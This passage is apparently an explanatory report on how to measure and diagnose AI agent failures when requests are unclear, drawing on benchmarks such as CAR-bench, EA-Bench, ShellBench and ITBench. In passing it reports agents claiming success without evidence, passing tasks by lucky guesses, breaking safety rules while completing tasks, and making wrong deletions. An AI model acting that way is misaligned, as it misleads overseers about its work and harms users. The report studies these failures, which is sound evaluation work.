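A category score can identify a weakness without showing its cause. As GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from minimal to high, its ambiguity score rose from 20.6% to 51.9%, but its time score fell from 5.2% to zero. When Froger and colleagues reran the time scenarios without counting the time the model took to generate text, its score rose to 34.4%. Much of the problem was therefore slowness rather than an inability to plan around deadlines, and the remedy for slowness is faster hardware or less deliberation on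 simple steps.

### Missing capabilities and inconsistent success in CAR-bench

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) built its categories by altering ordinary tasks. The agent is a car's voice assistant with 58 tools, 19 rules to follow and a simulated user. In the 100 ordinary tasks, the agent has everything it needs. In 90 missing-capability tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of a tool's settings or the information a tool returns, so that the request became impossible. To pass, the agent must admit this. For example, an assistant that can't look up routes should say so when a driver asks for a route to Paris.

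The other 50 tasks contain an ambiguity. If the driver's stored preferences include "always the fastest route", the agent should look them up, and asking the driver counts as a failure. If no stored information resolves the ambiguity, the agent should ask. Each cell shows pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) followed by pass^3 (success in all three).

| Model | Ordinary | Missing capability | Ambiguity |
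|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% → 80% | 71% → 48% | 68% → 46% |
| GPT-5 | 88% → 66% | 82% → 60% | 68% → 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 61% | 81% → 57% | 70% → 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% → 67% | 74% → 52% | 66% → 38% |

Of the tasks GPT-5 could solve at all, it reliably solved three quarters of the ordinary ones but only about half of the ambiguous ones. It evidently could find the right approach to these ambiguous tasks but often didn't use it. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of its failures on ambiguous tasks to acting before it had gathered the available information.

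The three categories have different passing conditions, so their scores can't be used to rank them by difficulty. An ordinary or ambiguous task requires the right final settings, correct intermediate steps and the expected lookups. A missing-capability task has no correct final state and is graded without those checks. An agent that called every request impossible could do well on missing-capability tasks while failing every ordinary one, so those two scores should be read together.

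The simulated user also makes mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues inspected all of GPT-5's failures over five runs and found that errors by the simulated user alone lowered its pass^5 by 6 points on ordinary tasks, 9 on missing-capability tasks and 8 on ambiguous ones. These distortions are modest, but larger than some of the gaps between leading models.

Scores by category can also show how narrow a model's training was. Salesforce's xLAM-2-32B, which was fine-tuned on records of *τ-bench* runs, solved 38% of the ordinary tasks in a single run, close to the 39% solved by the general model gpt-oss-120b. But it solved only 24% of the tasks with missing capabilities and 12% of the ambiguous tasks, while gpt-oss-120b solved 45% and 24%. Ordinary tasks in CAR-bench resemble those in *τ-bench*, so the fine-tuning may have taught xLAM-2-32B that format but not the judgement the other tasks require.

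In single runs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have the same average score across the three categories, 65.3%, but appear to have different weaknesses. Opus scored 77% on ordinary tasks, 63% on missing capabilities and 56% on ambiguity, while GPT-5 scored 76%, 74% and 46%. Kirmayr and colleagues describe the two models' weaknesses as complementary. However, the gap on ambiguity is only five tasks (28 against 23), and it shrinks to one (19 against 18) when a model must succeed in all three runs. GPT-5's lead on missing capabilities shrinks less, from 11 points to 8 (60% against 52%).

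### How much a small category can tell

A category score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If the agent's true success rate on that kind of task is $p$ and the category has $n$ tasks, each run once, then about 95% of the time the measured score will fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the truth. The margin is widest at $p = 50\%$, where it takes these values:

| Tasks in the category | Margin for one agent | Margin for the gap between two agents |
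|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 points | 24 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 90 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 160 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 7 points |

Froger and colleagues also offer a cheaper 160-scenario version of Gaia2. An even split among the five core capabilities would give each one 32 scenarios, so an agent with a true success rate of 50% could score 35% or 65% by chance. Halving this margin of error would require four times as many scenarios.

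The last column is calculated as if the two agents' results were unrelated, which is too pessimistic when both attempt the same tasks and fail many of the same ones. The tasks that only one agent solved are more informative. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 solved every ambiguous task that GPT-5 solved, plus five more. If either agent were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five, the same agent would solve all five one time in 16. If instead Opus alone solved 15 tasks and GPT-5 alone solved 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 42% of the time. Neither result would be convincing evidence that Opus handles ambiguity better.

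Repeating runs narrows the margin less than one might hope. With $k$ runs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the standard error (roughly half the 95% margin) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

If repeated runs of a scenario are independent ($\rho = 0$), running 160 scenarios three times each is as informative as running 480 scenarios once. If the runs always end the same way ($\rho = 1$), the extra runs add nothing. Froger and colleagues report an error of ±2.3 points for GPT-5's 51.9% on ambiguity, which matches the standard error for 480 independent results. The 95% margin is therefore about 4.5 points if the runs were independent and nearly 8 if they always ended the same way. Scenarios differ a lot in difficulty, so the right margin for estimating how GPT-5 would do on other ambiguous requests is probably somewhere in between.

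Comparing agents on many categories also makes a false alarm more likely. If two agents were equally good at all seven parts of Gaia2, and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about $1 - 0.95^7 = 30\%$. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The 15.4-point gap on ambiguity between GPT-5 at low effort and Claude 4 Sonnet is still significant after this correction. Even if repeated runs added no information, the margin of error for that gap would be about 10 points, or 14 with the correction. Sonnet's 5.2-point lead on execution isn't significant with or without the correction.

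Picking out an agent's worst category means comparing many categories, and one of them can score well below the others by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of six kinds of task and is tested on 32 tasks of each. On average, its lowest category score will be about 39% and its highest about 61%. It would be wrong to report the 39% as the agent's main weakness, because the agent is equally good at all six kinds of task.

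### Why tags on different tasks don't establish causes

A single task can be difficult in several ways at once, and putting it in just one category can't show that. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore tags each of its 134 personal-assistant tasks with up to six factors. A task may depend on several services, start from wrong or incomplete records, leave part of the goal implicit, or require the agent to keep stored knowledge up to date. Conditions may also change while the agent works, or the agent may have to confirm its result after earlier assumptions no longer hold. The researchers ran 17 models three times on every task and scored each run from 0 to 100.

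They then tested whether these factors predict scores better than a task's subject domain. A regression estimates how much of the variation in scores between tasks the labels can account for, a share written $R^2$. Domains and factors overlap, so the paper uses Shapley shares, which average what each explains on its own and what it adds to the other. With $D$ for domains and $F$ for factors, the share credited to domains is

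$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R^2_D + \left(R^2_{D+F} - R^2_F\right)\right].$$

For the five highest-scoring models, domains explain 9.6% of the variance on average and factors explain 18.6%. Knowing that a task involves an implicit goal is therefore more useful for predicting these models' scores than knowing that it involves email. For the six lowest-scoring models, domains explain slightly more than factors, at 17.7% and 16.1%. Long and colleagues suggest that weak models still lack basic competence in some domains.

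For the five best models, 71.8% of the variance remains unexplained. Some of it must be chance, since each task score averages only three runs. Tasks with the same tag can also differ greatly, because an unstated recipient may be easy to infer and an unstated budget impossible. And the regression adds up the factors' separate effects, so it misses cases where factors together lower scores by more than that sum. The explained shares are probably somewhat inflated, because with 134 tasks, randomly assigned labels for ten domains would explain about 7% of the variance, and six random tags about 5%. Unless the published figures already correct for this, domains explain very little for the best models, and the factors' lead over them is larger than it looks.

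Scores were on average 11.6 points lower on tasks that depend on several services, 17.4 lower on those with implicit goals, 17.0 lower on those whose conditions change during the work, and 20.6 lower on those that require checking the result in an altered state. The last two estimates are based on fewer tasks.

It is tempting to read these as the cost of each factor, but the factors overlap. Suppose that an implicit goal really costs 20 points and that depending on several services costs nothing. If 60% of the multi-service tasks also have an implicit goal, against 10% of the other tasks, multi-service tasks will score lower by

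$$20 \times (0.60 - 0.10) = 10 \text{ points}.$$

A tester would then work on a problem that doesn't exist. The size of the false drop in score also depends on the comparison group, and would be 12 points against tasks with no factors at all. Long and colleagues describe their comparison group both as tasks without the factor in question and as tasks with no factors, so it isn't clear how much of each figure is due to other factors.

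A regression with all six tags can separate the overlapping factors if enough tasks have one factor without the other. It can't correct for differences that nobody tagged. For example, if tasks with implicit goals also need more steps, their lower scores may be due to the extra steps.

Matched variants like AM-Bench's avoid this. The effect for each task is the agent's score on the full version minus its score on the altered one, so the task's own difficulty cancels out. LiveClawBench could use this design by making a second version of each implicit-goal task, with an added sentence that states the goal. If scores rose by much less than 17.4 points, something else about those tasks would explain the rest.

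Matching also usually gives a more precise answer. Suppose an agent solves 35 of 50 full requests and 23 of the altered versions, failing 15 tasks it had solved before and solving 3 it had failed. The drop is 24 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. With two separate sets of 50 tasks, the margin would be about 19 points, and a tester would need roughly 50% more tasks in each set to get the same precision as the matched design. A matched comparison still measures the effect only for the tasks chosen, and only if the altered version changes just one thing, which is not true of some of AM-Bench's missing-constraint requests.

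Long and colleagues' study of the agents' behaviour is also only suggestive. Across the 17 models, calling the same tool many times in a row was associated with lower scores (a correlation of −0.58), and checking after a change with higher ones (+0.35). With 17 models, a correlation must reach about ±0.48 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the first does. One pattern that deserves follow-up is that the best agents took more steps when tasks depended on several services, but barely changed their behaviour when goals were implicit, even though scores fell sharply. They apparently carried out a reasonable plan for the wrong goal, so a tester looking for signs of struggle would have missed the mistake.

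### Categories that point to a remedy

LiveClawBench also sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and the highest-scoring model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, falls from 95.6 on the easy tasks to 25.9 on the hard ones. A developer can't tell from this drop what to fix, because the labels are based on the scores of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and "hard" mostly means that this capable model failed the task.

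A useful category groups failures that call for the same change. By that standard, CAR-bench's ambiguity tasks should really be two categories. An agent that bothers the driver about a stored preference needs to search more and ask less, while an agent that picks a route without asking needs the opposite, and both lower the same score. Gaia2's ambiguity split has a similar problem, since an out-of-stock item and a missing pickup point need different responses. For the sales report, a tester could divide tasks like this:

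| What the task tests | A typical failure | A change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manager knows the detail | The agent emails the whole department | Ask before any step that can't be undone |
| The detail is in a file | The agent asks who approves reports, though the policy names the person | Search before asking |
| Nobody and no tool can supply it | The agent invents a total for a branch with no records | Report what is unavailable |
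| Two files disagree | The agent copies an outdated total | Compare dates and definitions before choosing |
| The agent has the facts and must report them | The table is right but omits the €26,000 difference | Check the draft against the request |

The last row is easy to overlook, but *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it matters a great deal. The study tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks in workspaces full of old and conflicting files. The three best models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed between 61.4% and 62.5% of their runs. On the 90 tasks with written criteria, a run passes only if it meets every criterion, and half the tasks have eight or more. An agent that met each of eight independent criteria 95% of the time would pass only 66% of its runs, so an agent can do almost everything right and still have a modest total score.

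ShellBench's most relevant breakdown is by criterion within a task. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email says it is closed for a private party. Of 846 runs, 828 (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed. Another 518 met every criterion except naming the files that supported the choice, so 87% would have passed without that requirement. A developer who saw only the pass rate might conclude that agents can't handle conflicting records. Whether the source requirement deserves so much weight depends on the reader, though a manager who has to defend the sales report would probably want the sources.

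The problem in the restaurant task also appears in other tasks. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), an article on ShellBench's first results, reports that 51% of failures to complete a task involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those the agent had already collected it. If so, about 44% of the failures call for a better final check, and more searching wouldn't help.

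It is just as important to score correctness and safety separately. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among the 26,151 runs in the first results that met the correctness requirements, or about one for every ten. Success also varied between runs of the same task. Koc's *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but 48.8% all three times. Some of that gap may come from the judge model, which graded each run only once.

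An overall average can also hide that a different harness might reduce failures. Among the five best models, the typical spread between harnesses was 9.6 points, compared with 7.9 points between models. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of its runs in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code. Someone using that model in Claude Code might well gain more from changing the harness than from changing the model.

Finer categories suggest more specific remedies, but each contains fewer tasks. A margin of error of 10 points requires about 96 tasks per category, so the five categories for the sales report would need nearly 500 in total. A small company won't write that many, but it could start with two or three broad categories, use matched variants, and divide a category only when its score is low enough to justify the work.

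The wholesaler also needs a fair way to test the remedy. If it picks the lowest-scoring category, adds an instruction and retests on new tasks, the score will probably rise even if the instruction is useless, because bad luck helped make that category the lowest. Running the old version of the agent on the same new tasks gives an estimate of how much the score would have risen without the instruction. The other categories need retesting too, since an agent that has learned to ask about a missing recipient may start asking about recipients the manager has already named.

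## How can a tester tell a sound success from a lucky guess and find the step that failed?

A category score counts successes without showing how the agent reached them. Suppose an agent is asked to email the sales report to "the team" and guesses, correctly, that this means the four regional heads. A grader that looks only at the sent email passes the run, but next quarter the same agent may guess that the team is the whole sales department. To tell a sound success from a lucky guess, a tester also has to check which facts the agent had when it acted.

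### Giving credit only for facts the agent obtained

*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) does this with 63 office tasks adapted from three older benchmarks. It represents each task as a dependency graph, in which nodes are operations, such as reading a file or calculating a total, and arrows show which operations need the output of others. In one task, the agent orders supplies for a camping trip. It has to read the list of required items and the emails in which people promise to bring some of them, work out what Sam finally promised, subtract the promised items and order the rest. Every later step depends on Sam's promise, so hiding or contradicting that fact can change what the agent orders.

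The researchers used the graphs to decide where to withhold facts, contradict them or bury them among irrelevant material. Automated checks tested whether an agent could still infer a withheld fact, and whether the files showed which of two conflicting statements took precedence. Human experts then removed versions that no real user would plausibly write. Of 792 candidates, 232 remained, made up of the 63 full requests and 169 imperfect ones. Nine models each attempted every version once, with a simulated user who answered only from a fixed set of facts.

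A correct result earns grounded credit if the agent had obtained the facts that result depends on, either from the files or from the user. Otherwise the credit is ungrounded. If the agent asks the user for a fact, it counts only once the user has supplied it.

The 33 Easy tasks are structured office jobs with a pass mark. With imperfect requests, the models passed 635 of 1,026 attempts at these tasks, but about 144 of those successes (22.7%) were ungrounded. Counting only grounded successes lowers the pass rate from 62% to 48%. The table shows six of the models. Its middle columns cover 23 tasks with one fact withheld, and its last two cover 23 tasks with one fact in conflict.

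| Model | Full request | One missing: passed | Grounded | One conflict: passed | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 83% | 83% | 78% | 78% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 78% | 52% | 74% | 57% |
| HY4 | 97% | 78% | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 52% | 26% | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 85% | 70% | 39% | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67% | 78% | 43% | 61% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the 23 tasks with a missing fact, and half of those passes were ungrounded. GPT-6 Astra had no ungrounded passes in either group, so its lead over Kimi K3 on missing facts grows from 4 points to 30 when only grounded successes count. (Gemini's higher score with a fact missing doesn't mean that it benefits from gaps, since the full requests cover ten more tasks.)

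Xu and colleagues call a success ungrounded if the agent guessed blindly or if it submitted a correct answer without reviewing all the relevant files. For GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, the total score equals the grounded score on full requests and on requests with irrelevant material added. The two scores differ only when a fact is missing or disputed, so guessing is probably the main cause of ungrounded successes.

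### Counting the questions an agent should have asked

EA-Bench also compares the number of facts an agent asks for, $Q$, with the smallest number of answers that would settle what the correct result is, $I$:

$$E = Q - I.$$

Suppose the manager's request leaves out the recipients and the approver, and no file names either, so $I = 2$.

| What the agent asks about | Q | E |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and approver | 2 | 0 |
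| Recipients, approver and currency, which a file states | 3 | +1 |
| Nothing | 0 | −2 |
| Currency and page size, both in the files | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent asked for the right number of facts but learned neither of the ones it needed, so $E$ is informative only alongside grounded credit. Averages of $E$ can also mislead, because one agent's needless questions cancel out questions another agent failed to ask.

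$I$ can also be smaller than the number of gaps. If the manager would say the report is only for her own files, nobody has to approve it, so the second question is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the correct results under different possible values of the hidden facts and find the smallest set of answers that leaves only one result.

In failed attempts at Easy tasks, the average $E$ was negative for all nine models, and lower than in successful attempts. Agents that give up early also ask less, but that explains few of these failures. In 332 of the 391 failures with imperfect requests, the agent produced a wrong result rather than leaving out an answer or a step. GPT-5.5, for example, passed the camping task when given the full request. With an imperfect request, it decided on its own that Sam's conditional promise didn't count, ordered four sleeping pads and failed.

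Some agents also asked for information they already had. Kimi K3 asked which address was Grant's, although a task file identified it. The task needed no questions, so $E$ is +1.

Depending on the model, imperfect requests lowered the pass rate on Easy tasks by 5.3 to 24.5 points and the grounded pass rate by 5.9 to 40.4 points. The next table gives the average change in the pass rate relative to full versions of the same tasks, across all nine models.

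| Change to the request | Tasks | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing | 29 | −19.2 points |
| Facts in conflict | 32 | −14.9 points |
| Several problems combined | 9 | −27.6 points |
| Irrelevant material added | 12 | +1.9 points |

Irrelevant material mostly added work. Kimi K3 averaged 11.7 tool calls with full requests and 26.0 on the six versions with the most distractors, though those versions cover only some of the tasks.

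The 30 Hard tasks, which involve long analyses of many files, reveal almost nothing about how agents handle imperfect requests. With full information, GPT-6 Astra scored 54 out of 100 on them and no other model reached 18. Most models' scores therefore had little room to fall, and no kind of change measurably lowered the scores. To measure the effect of missing facts, a tester needs tasks that the agent can do when it has those facts.

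### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A negative $E$ shows that the agent asked too little, but a tester has to read the trace to find where it should have asked. Error messages are little help, because agents often finish a wrong run without producing one, as *MAESTRO* (2026) found for multi-agent systems.

Suppose the agent preparing the sales report opens only the sales department's spreadsheet and notes at step 3 that €438,000 is the official total. At step 4 it reads a policy that requires finance's figures, but at step 5 it still builds the table with €438,000. One annotator may mark step 3 as the failure, because the false belief began there, while another may mark step 5, because the agent ignored the policy. The choice affects the remedy, since an agent that failed at step 3 may need to compare files before choosing one, while an agent that failed at step 5 may need to check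 its draft against the policy.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure from its decisive step. The origin is the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, and it can come later than the origin. In the sales report, correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have prevented the failure, so a tester needs a written rule for choosing between them, such as marking the earliest step that qualifies.

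When a tool returns bad information, *SearchAuditor* (2026) marks the tool call as the failed step if the call itself was a mistake, and otherwise marks the first step that misread or misused the result. In DRNoise, the search that returns the false supplier review may be sensible, in which case the annotator would mark the step where the agent accepts the review's claim.

A tester can use the procedure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Three experts divided the failed runs among themselves and recorded, for each run, the agent responsible, the step, the reason and whether they were certain. They then settled the uncertain cases together and cross-checked the rest. To check how reliable the labels are, a tester should also have at least two people label the same runs before they discuss them.

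Raw agreement between the two can be deceptive when a label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two annotators agree on a share $p_o$ of runs, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two model judges agreed in 80% of cases on whether wrong reasoning had driven a team's decision, but kappa was only 0.17. By this formula, chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, which is what two judges reach if each gives the label to a random 14% of runs.

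How well annotators agree depends on the task and on what they are labelling. For the critical error step, the three annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on code repair. The code-repair figure overstates their agreement because it excludes 24 of 110 runs on which no two annotators chose the same step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators reached 0.64 for the step on a similar scale before any discussion. For the category of mistake in code repair, kappa in *TRAJDEBUG* was 0.38. Its annotators evidently agreed more on where a run went wrong than on what kind of mistake it was, so a tester should probably merge categories that annotators confuse before comparing how often each occurs.

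Models can help diagnose failed runs but can't yet replace human reviewers. In *ReCast* (2026), three model judges named the same root-cause step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs, and people had to decide 384 of the others. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had a model draft the labels for 1,184 failed coding runs and two people check them independently. The two people's agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, though it may have been higher because both read the same draft.

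A tester can start with a random sample of 50 traces, which is enough to find most kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common the rare ones are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that random samples of 50 traces, drawn from 3,211 failures, contained all its broad categories and 81% of its 26 specific labels.

### What failure labels revealed about ITBench agents

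MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a ready-made set of 14 failure labels in three groups: flaws in the system's design (such as repeating steps or losing earlier conversation), poor coordination (such as failing to ask for clarification) and poor checking of the result. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents find the causes of faults in IT systems. In the table, recall is the share of true causes that the agent named.

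| Model | Mean recall | Labels per failed run | Main problem | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | Declares success without proof | Require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before it can finish |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Quits too early or doesn't know when to stop | Let a program outside the model control when it stops |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | Small errors build up, and it loses earlier conversation in 24% of runs | Keep the context clean and catch errors early |

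Sebin and colleagues recommend that when an input is ambiguous, the harness should allow the agent only to ask questions or read until the ambiguity is resolved. This is sensible and would have prevented many of the wrong deletions in UnderSpecBench. But the 310 traces are weak evidence for it, because none come from Granite or Llama models, which the article mainly links with failure to ask.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones helped rule out harmless labels. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Such repetition is normal when an engineer rechecks a measurement to see whether a system has recovered. A developer who counted labels only in failed runs might have tried to stop it.

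The comparison is less helpful for "incorrect verification", which was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure, but also list it among the flaws from which agents recover. The link is partly circular, because an agent that confidently submits a wrong answer has almost by definition verified it badly. The article also reports no trial of its recommended fixes on ITBench. In earlier work with MAST, better prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6% and structural changes by up to 53%.

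Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, found that agents on the same benchmark had often never fetched the evidence. Agents rarely ignored evidence they had, unlike in the few DRNoise failures that Nie and colleagues examined closely. None of the MAST labels that Sebin and colleagues describe covers a record the agent never opened, so an annotator using them would tend to label the premature declaration of success that followed.

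The difference affects which remedy would work. A required check before finishing might stop a wrong diagnosis, but it wouldn't help the agent decide where to look next. Jha and colleagues built a system in which an ordinary program directs the search through connected services and the model judges one service at a time. Its F1 score, based on the majority of runs, was seven times as high on average. The new system differs from the old in several ways, so the gain doesn't prove the diagnosis of the agent's failures, but it is stronger evidence than a count of labels.

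MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of MAST's coordination failures can occur only where agents communicate with each other. A single agent may therefore show fewer kinds of failure simply because fewer labels can apply to it.

### Simulated users who help too much

An overly helpful simulated user can hide the failure a tester is looking for. If the user volunteers that the finance director must approve the report, an agent that would never have asked now has that fact, and its success counts as grounded.

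In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people, instead of a language model, play the customer in the 165 tasks of *τ-bench*. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% at best. The simulated customers put more details in each message and complained less. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's.

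Some of the gap may come from people misreading their instructions, since they were also playing a role. But Tang and colleagues also found in Ask2Decide that people left out the decisive fact far more often than an ordinary simulated user did. Making the simulation more realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more as people had, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

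The choice of simulator also matters. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. Success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. On the three hardest of a smaller set of 18 tasks, the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people in the United States. On three moderate tasks, success fell from 60% with the simulated customer to 39.0% with people. Chance explains some of the improvement on the hardest tasks, because the researchers chose them for those five failures, but it doesn't readily explain the drop on the moderate ones.

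Averages across users can also hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A tester who uses only one simulated customer, writing in one style, would miss this gap.

EA-Bench's simulated user answers only what the agent asks, which limits how many facts it leaks. A tester can also have a few people play the user in a sample of the tasks, to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

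### Judges and answer keys that are wrong

Model judges have their own biases. After the *τ-bench* conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's manner much more favourably than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that 87.5% of the main failure labels in its own check matched exactly. In *MAESTRO*, judges given identical inputs and definitions still disagreed about causes. A tester should therefore check a model judge against people on each label it assigns, because agreement can be good overall but poor on the label that matters.

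Fixed answer keys avoid inconsistent judging but can be wrong. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) therefore used the other 26 tasks and compared the results with those for the full set.

Scores for accuracy, safety and predictability all rose considerably on the clean tasks. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Suppose an agent is 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. If a faulty answer key rejects one in five of its correct answers, its measured success rate falls to 72%, and it looks overconfident by 18 points.

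Removing the errors didn't reliably improve consistency, and the formula suggests why. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its runs on task $t$, Rabanser and colleagues score its consistency on that task as

$$(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

An agent that fails all five runs of a task gets a consistency score of 1, the same as an agent that passes all five, while one that passes three scores 0.04. An answer key that rejects every answer therefore makes an agent look perfectly consistent on that task, and removing the task can lower the agent's average consistency score.

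People's judgments of success also differ from the answer key's. Of the conversations that *τ-bench* marked as failures, the human customers judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Not all of these differences are errors in the key, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. But a tester with little time should read these traces first, because they are a good place to look for errors.

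### One failed run is a small sample

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents often failed tasks they had completed in other runs. This happened even with the temperature set to zero, where models allowed it, to remove deliberate randomness from their choice of words. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

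Jha and colleagues found the same in ITBench. Gemini 3 Flash found the cause in at least one run in 89% of scenarios, in most runs in 74%, and in every run in only 51%.

Such variation makes it easy to blame the wrong step. Suppose a tester corrects step 3 of a failed run on a sales report, and the agent then completes the report successfully. If the agent succeeds in half its attempts from that point without any correction, it might have succeeded this time anyway. The tester has to restart the agent from step 3 several times with the correction and several times without it, and compare the success rates. The tester can also check successful runs of the same task, because a mistake that appears in most of them probably didn't cause the failure.

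Wording also affects results. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the research, lists this sensitivity as one of the main differences between models. It affects every test with matched variants, since removing a fact from a request also changes its wording. A tester can check for this by adding a reworded request that keeps every fact. If the agent's score also falls on that version, the missing fact doesn't fully explain the original drop.

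## What training data teaches agents to resolve unclear requests?

Matched variants can be used to train an agent as well as to test it. A developer who deletes a fact from a complete request knows what is missing, which question would recover it and how the user would reply, and can still use the original task's grader. One complete request for the sales report could yield three training examples:

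| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| "Email the report to the four regional heads" | Start work |
| "Email the report to the team" | Ask who is on the team |
| "Email the report to the team. The office moved last month." | Ask who is on the team |

The training mix needs complete requests because a model that sees only incomplete ones may learn to ask for clarification every time. The third example keeps the model from treating any longer request as complete. Pu and colleagues' pipeline for LHAW could supply many such examples, since it also checks which deletions make agents fail.

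### Ambiguous questions and their clear counterparts

Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, built a small training set of this kind from questions about photographs. One question asks whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, which nobody can tell from the season without knowing where the photographer was. The set has 266 ambiguous questions, each lacking a single fact, and 266 contrasting ones that need no clarification because the researchers added the missing fact. They also wrote versions with an irrelevant fact, which still need clarification.

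They fine-tuned three small models to choose between asking for clarification and answering. The published precision and recall imply that the largest, with 7 billion parameters, originally asked for clarification on 16 of 42 ambiguous test questions and 8 of 42 clear ones. After training, those counts rose to 35 and 18. Training more than doubled both useful and needless requests, and the share of correct decisions rose only from 60% to 70%. The trained 3-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on about half the questions of each kind, no better than chance.

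The models were more successful at learning what to ask. Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of each model to write the questions. Human ratings of the 7-billion-parameter model's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.88 on a 0-to-1 scale. But one of the rewards is flawed because it gives 0.5 points whenever the user's reply changes the model's answer, even if the new answer is wrong.

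### Bug reports with details removed

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) applied the same method to bug reports from SWE-Gym, a collection of real code-repair tasks for training. They had DeepSeek-V3 remove information from each report, list what was missing and write questions asking for it. They discarded any question that mentioned something named only in the full report, because it would have taught the model being trained to ask about things it had no way of knowing about, such as a particular function.

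This gave them 3,000 pairs of reports and questions for supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 further reports for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, only for asking questions. A separate coding agent, which they didn't train, received the answers and repaired the code.

Fine-tuning left two faults. The model often asked about details already in the report, and it used generic questions that would fit almost any bug. To correct these, the researchers scored each set of questions in four ways:

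| Reward | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Questions that the incomplete report already answers |
| Diversity | Questions that resemble each other or those asked about other reports |
| Answerability | Questions that even the full report doesn't answer |
| Relevance | Questions about kinds of information that contribute little to a repair |

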